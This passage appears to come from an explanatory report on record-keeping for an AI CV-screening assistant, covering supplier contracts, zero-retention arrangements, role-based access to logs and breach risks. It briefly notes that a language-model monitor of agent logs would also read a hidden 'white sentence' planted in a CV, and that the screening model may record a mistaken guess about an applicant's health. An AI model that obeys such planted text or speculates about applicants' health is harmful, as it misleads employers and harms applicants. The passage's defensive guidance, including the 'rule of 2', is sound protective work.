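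### When the supplier holds part of the record

If the assistant calls a language model through an API, no single organisation has the whole record. The employer's contract is with the software company, which has a separate contract with the model's supplier, so the software company has to secure some of these terms for the employer.

| Evidence | Holder | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|---|
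| Finished prompt, retrieved documents, full output | Software company | Export in a readable format, during the contract and after it ends |
| Exact model version | Model's supplier | The version with every reply, and notice before a change or withdrawal |
| Server and routing data | Model's supplier | The same retention period as the texts, and a shared request identifier |
| Changes by the supplier's filters | Model's supplier | A notice with each reply that a filter altered or blocked |
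| Recruiters' decisions | Employer | Limits on what the software company may do with them |

The contract should also let the employer place a hold on all these records with one request, and set a deadline for the other parties to comply. Otherwise, the employer might preserve its CVs promptly while the supplier's routing data expires on its usual schedule. Notice of a model's withdrawal is also valuable because it gives the employer a last chance to run replays on the old version.

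Some suppliers offer zero retention, which means they don't store the content of requests and replies. A privacy notice from EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, describes such an arrangement for GPT@EC, an AI tool for EU staff. The cloud provider's abuse monitoring, which could have scanned users' content, is turned off, and GPT@EC's own scanner checks the traffic instead. The provider doesn't store inputs or outputs, and its contract restricts it from viewing them.

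AEPD recommends zero retention for components that serve several purposes, such as a language model. The component records where a request came from and what type it was, and the organisation responsible for the data keeps the content in its own log. This is sensible for the screening assistant because it leaves one fewer copy of each CV that could be stolen. But the employer's log is then the only record of the content, so nobody can recover a prompt that the software fails to save. An auditor also can't check the log against the supplier's copies, the way Dai and colleagues did.

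A supplier that retains no content can still keep the request identifier, model version and server for each call, and the employer should ask it to do so. These records don't reveal what a CV said, but they would expose a routing fault like the one Anthropic had in 2025. The contract should specify which data "zero retention" covers, because the term alone doesn't make this clear.

### Who may read what

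The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to protect logged information with regard to the different purposes that different people have for it, according to the sample from iTeh Standards. It has separate headings on access for third parties, AI users and AI providers. For the screening assistant, the division could look like this:

| Reader | Access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who keeps the system running | Versions, times, errors and rates, without CV text | Routine |
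| Investigator | Full texts of the suspicious cases and the comparison cases | Approval for a named inquiry, ending when it closes |
| Authority | The records its request covers | A reasoned request under the Act or other legal power |
| Applicant | Her own CV text, score and decision, and whether a person reviewed it | Proof of identity, with other people's data removed |

Someone other than the investigator should hold the key to the pseudonyms. The applicant's copy may also have to include any of the model's written reasoning about her, even an unflattering or mistaken guess about her health.

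Software may need access as well. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports the ICO's suggestion that organisations may need a standalone system to monitor agents' logs, interpret them and intervene. If that system is itself a language model, it will read the white sentence too. AEPD sets out a "rule of 2" for such cases. An agent may process untrusted material, reach sensitive data or act without supervision, but should never do all three. A monitor that reads CVs already does the first two, so it should alert a person and leave the intervention to them.

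The log is attractive to thieves because it holds in one place data they would otherwise have to gather from many. EDPS (2025) recommends pseudonymising the data to limit the harm from a breach, encrypting it in storage, and granting access according to each person's role. It also warns that an API can reveal more than intended if developers leave debugging functions on in a live system. Engineers can easily overlook this risk with a log because they often build the first version for debugging. The employer should also record every time someone opens a CV text, since a curious employee can misuse the log without breaking in.

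Those access records, like the recruiters' decisions, describe the employer's own staff. AEPD warns that logs can amount to profiles of the employees who use a system, but also accepts that traceability can help to prevent abuse and bias by those employees. The employer can respect both points by keeping a recruiter's decision for longer than the records of how she worked. The decision belongs with the application, and the employer may need to know who made it if a claim arrives four years later. Records of when she logged in and opened each CV can be deleted within a year. Line managers should not have access to either for routine appraisals, and the log's written purpose should rule out that use before a manager asks for it.
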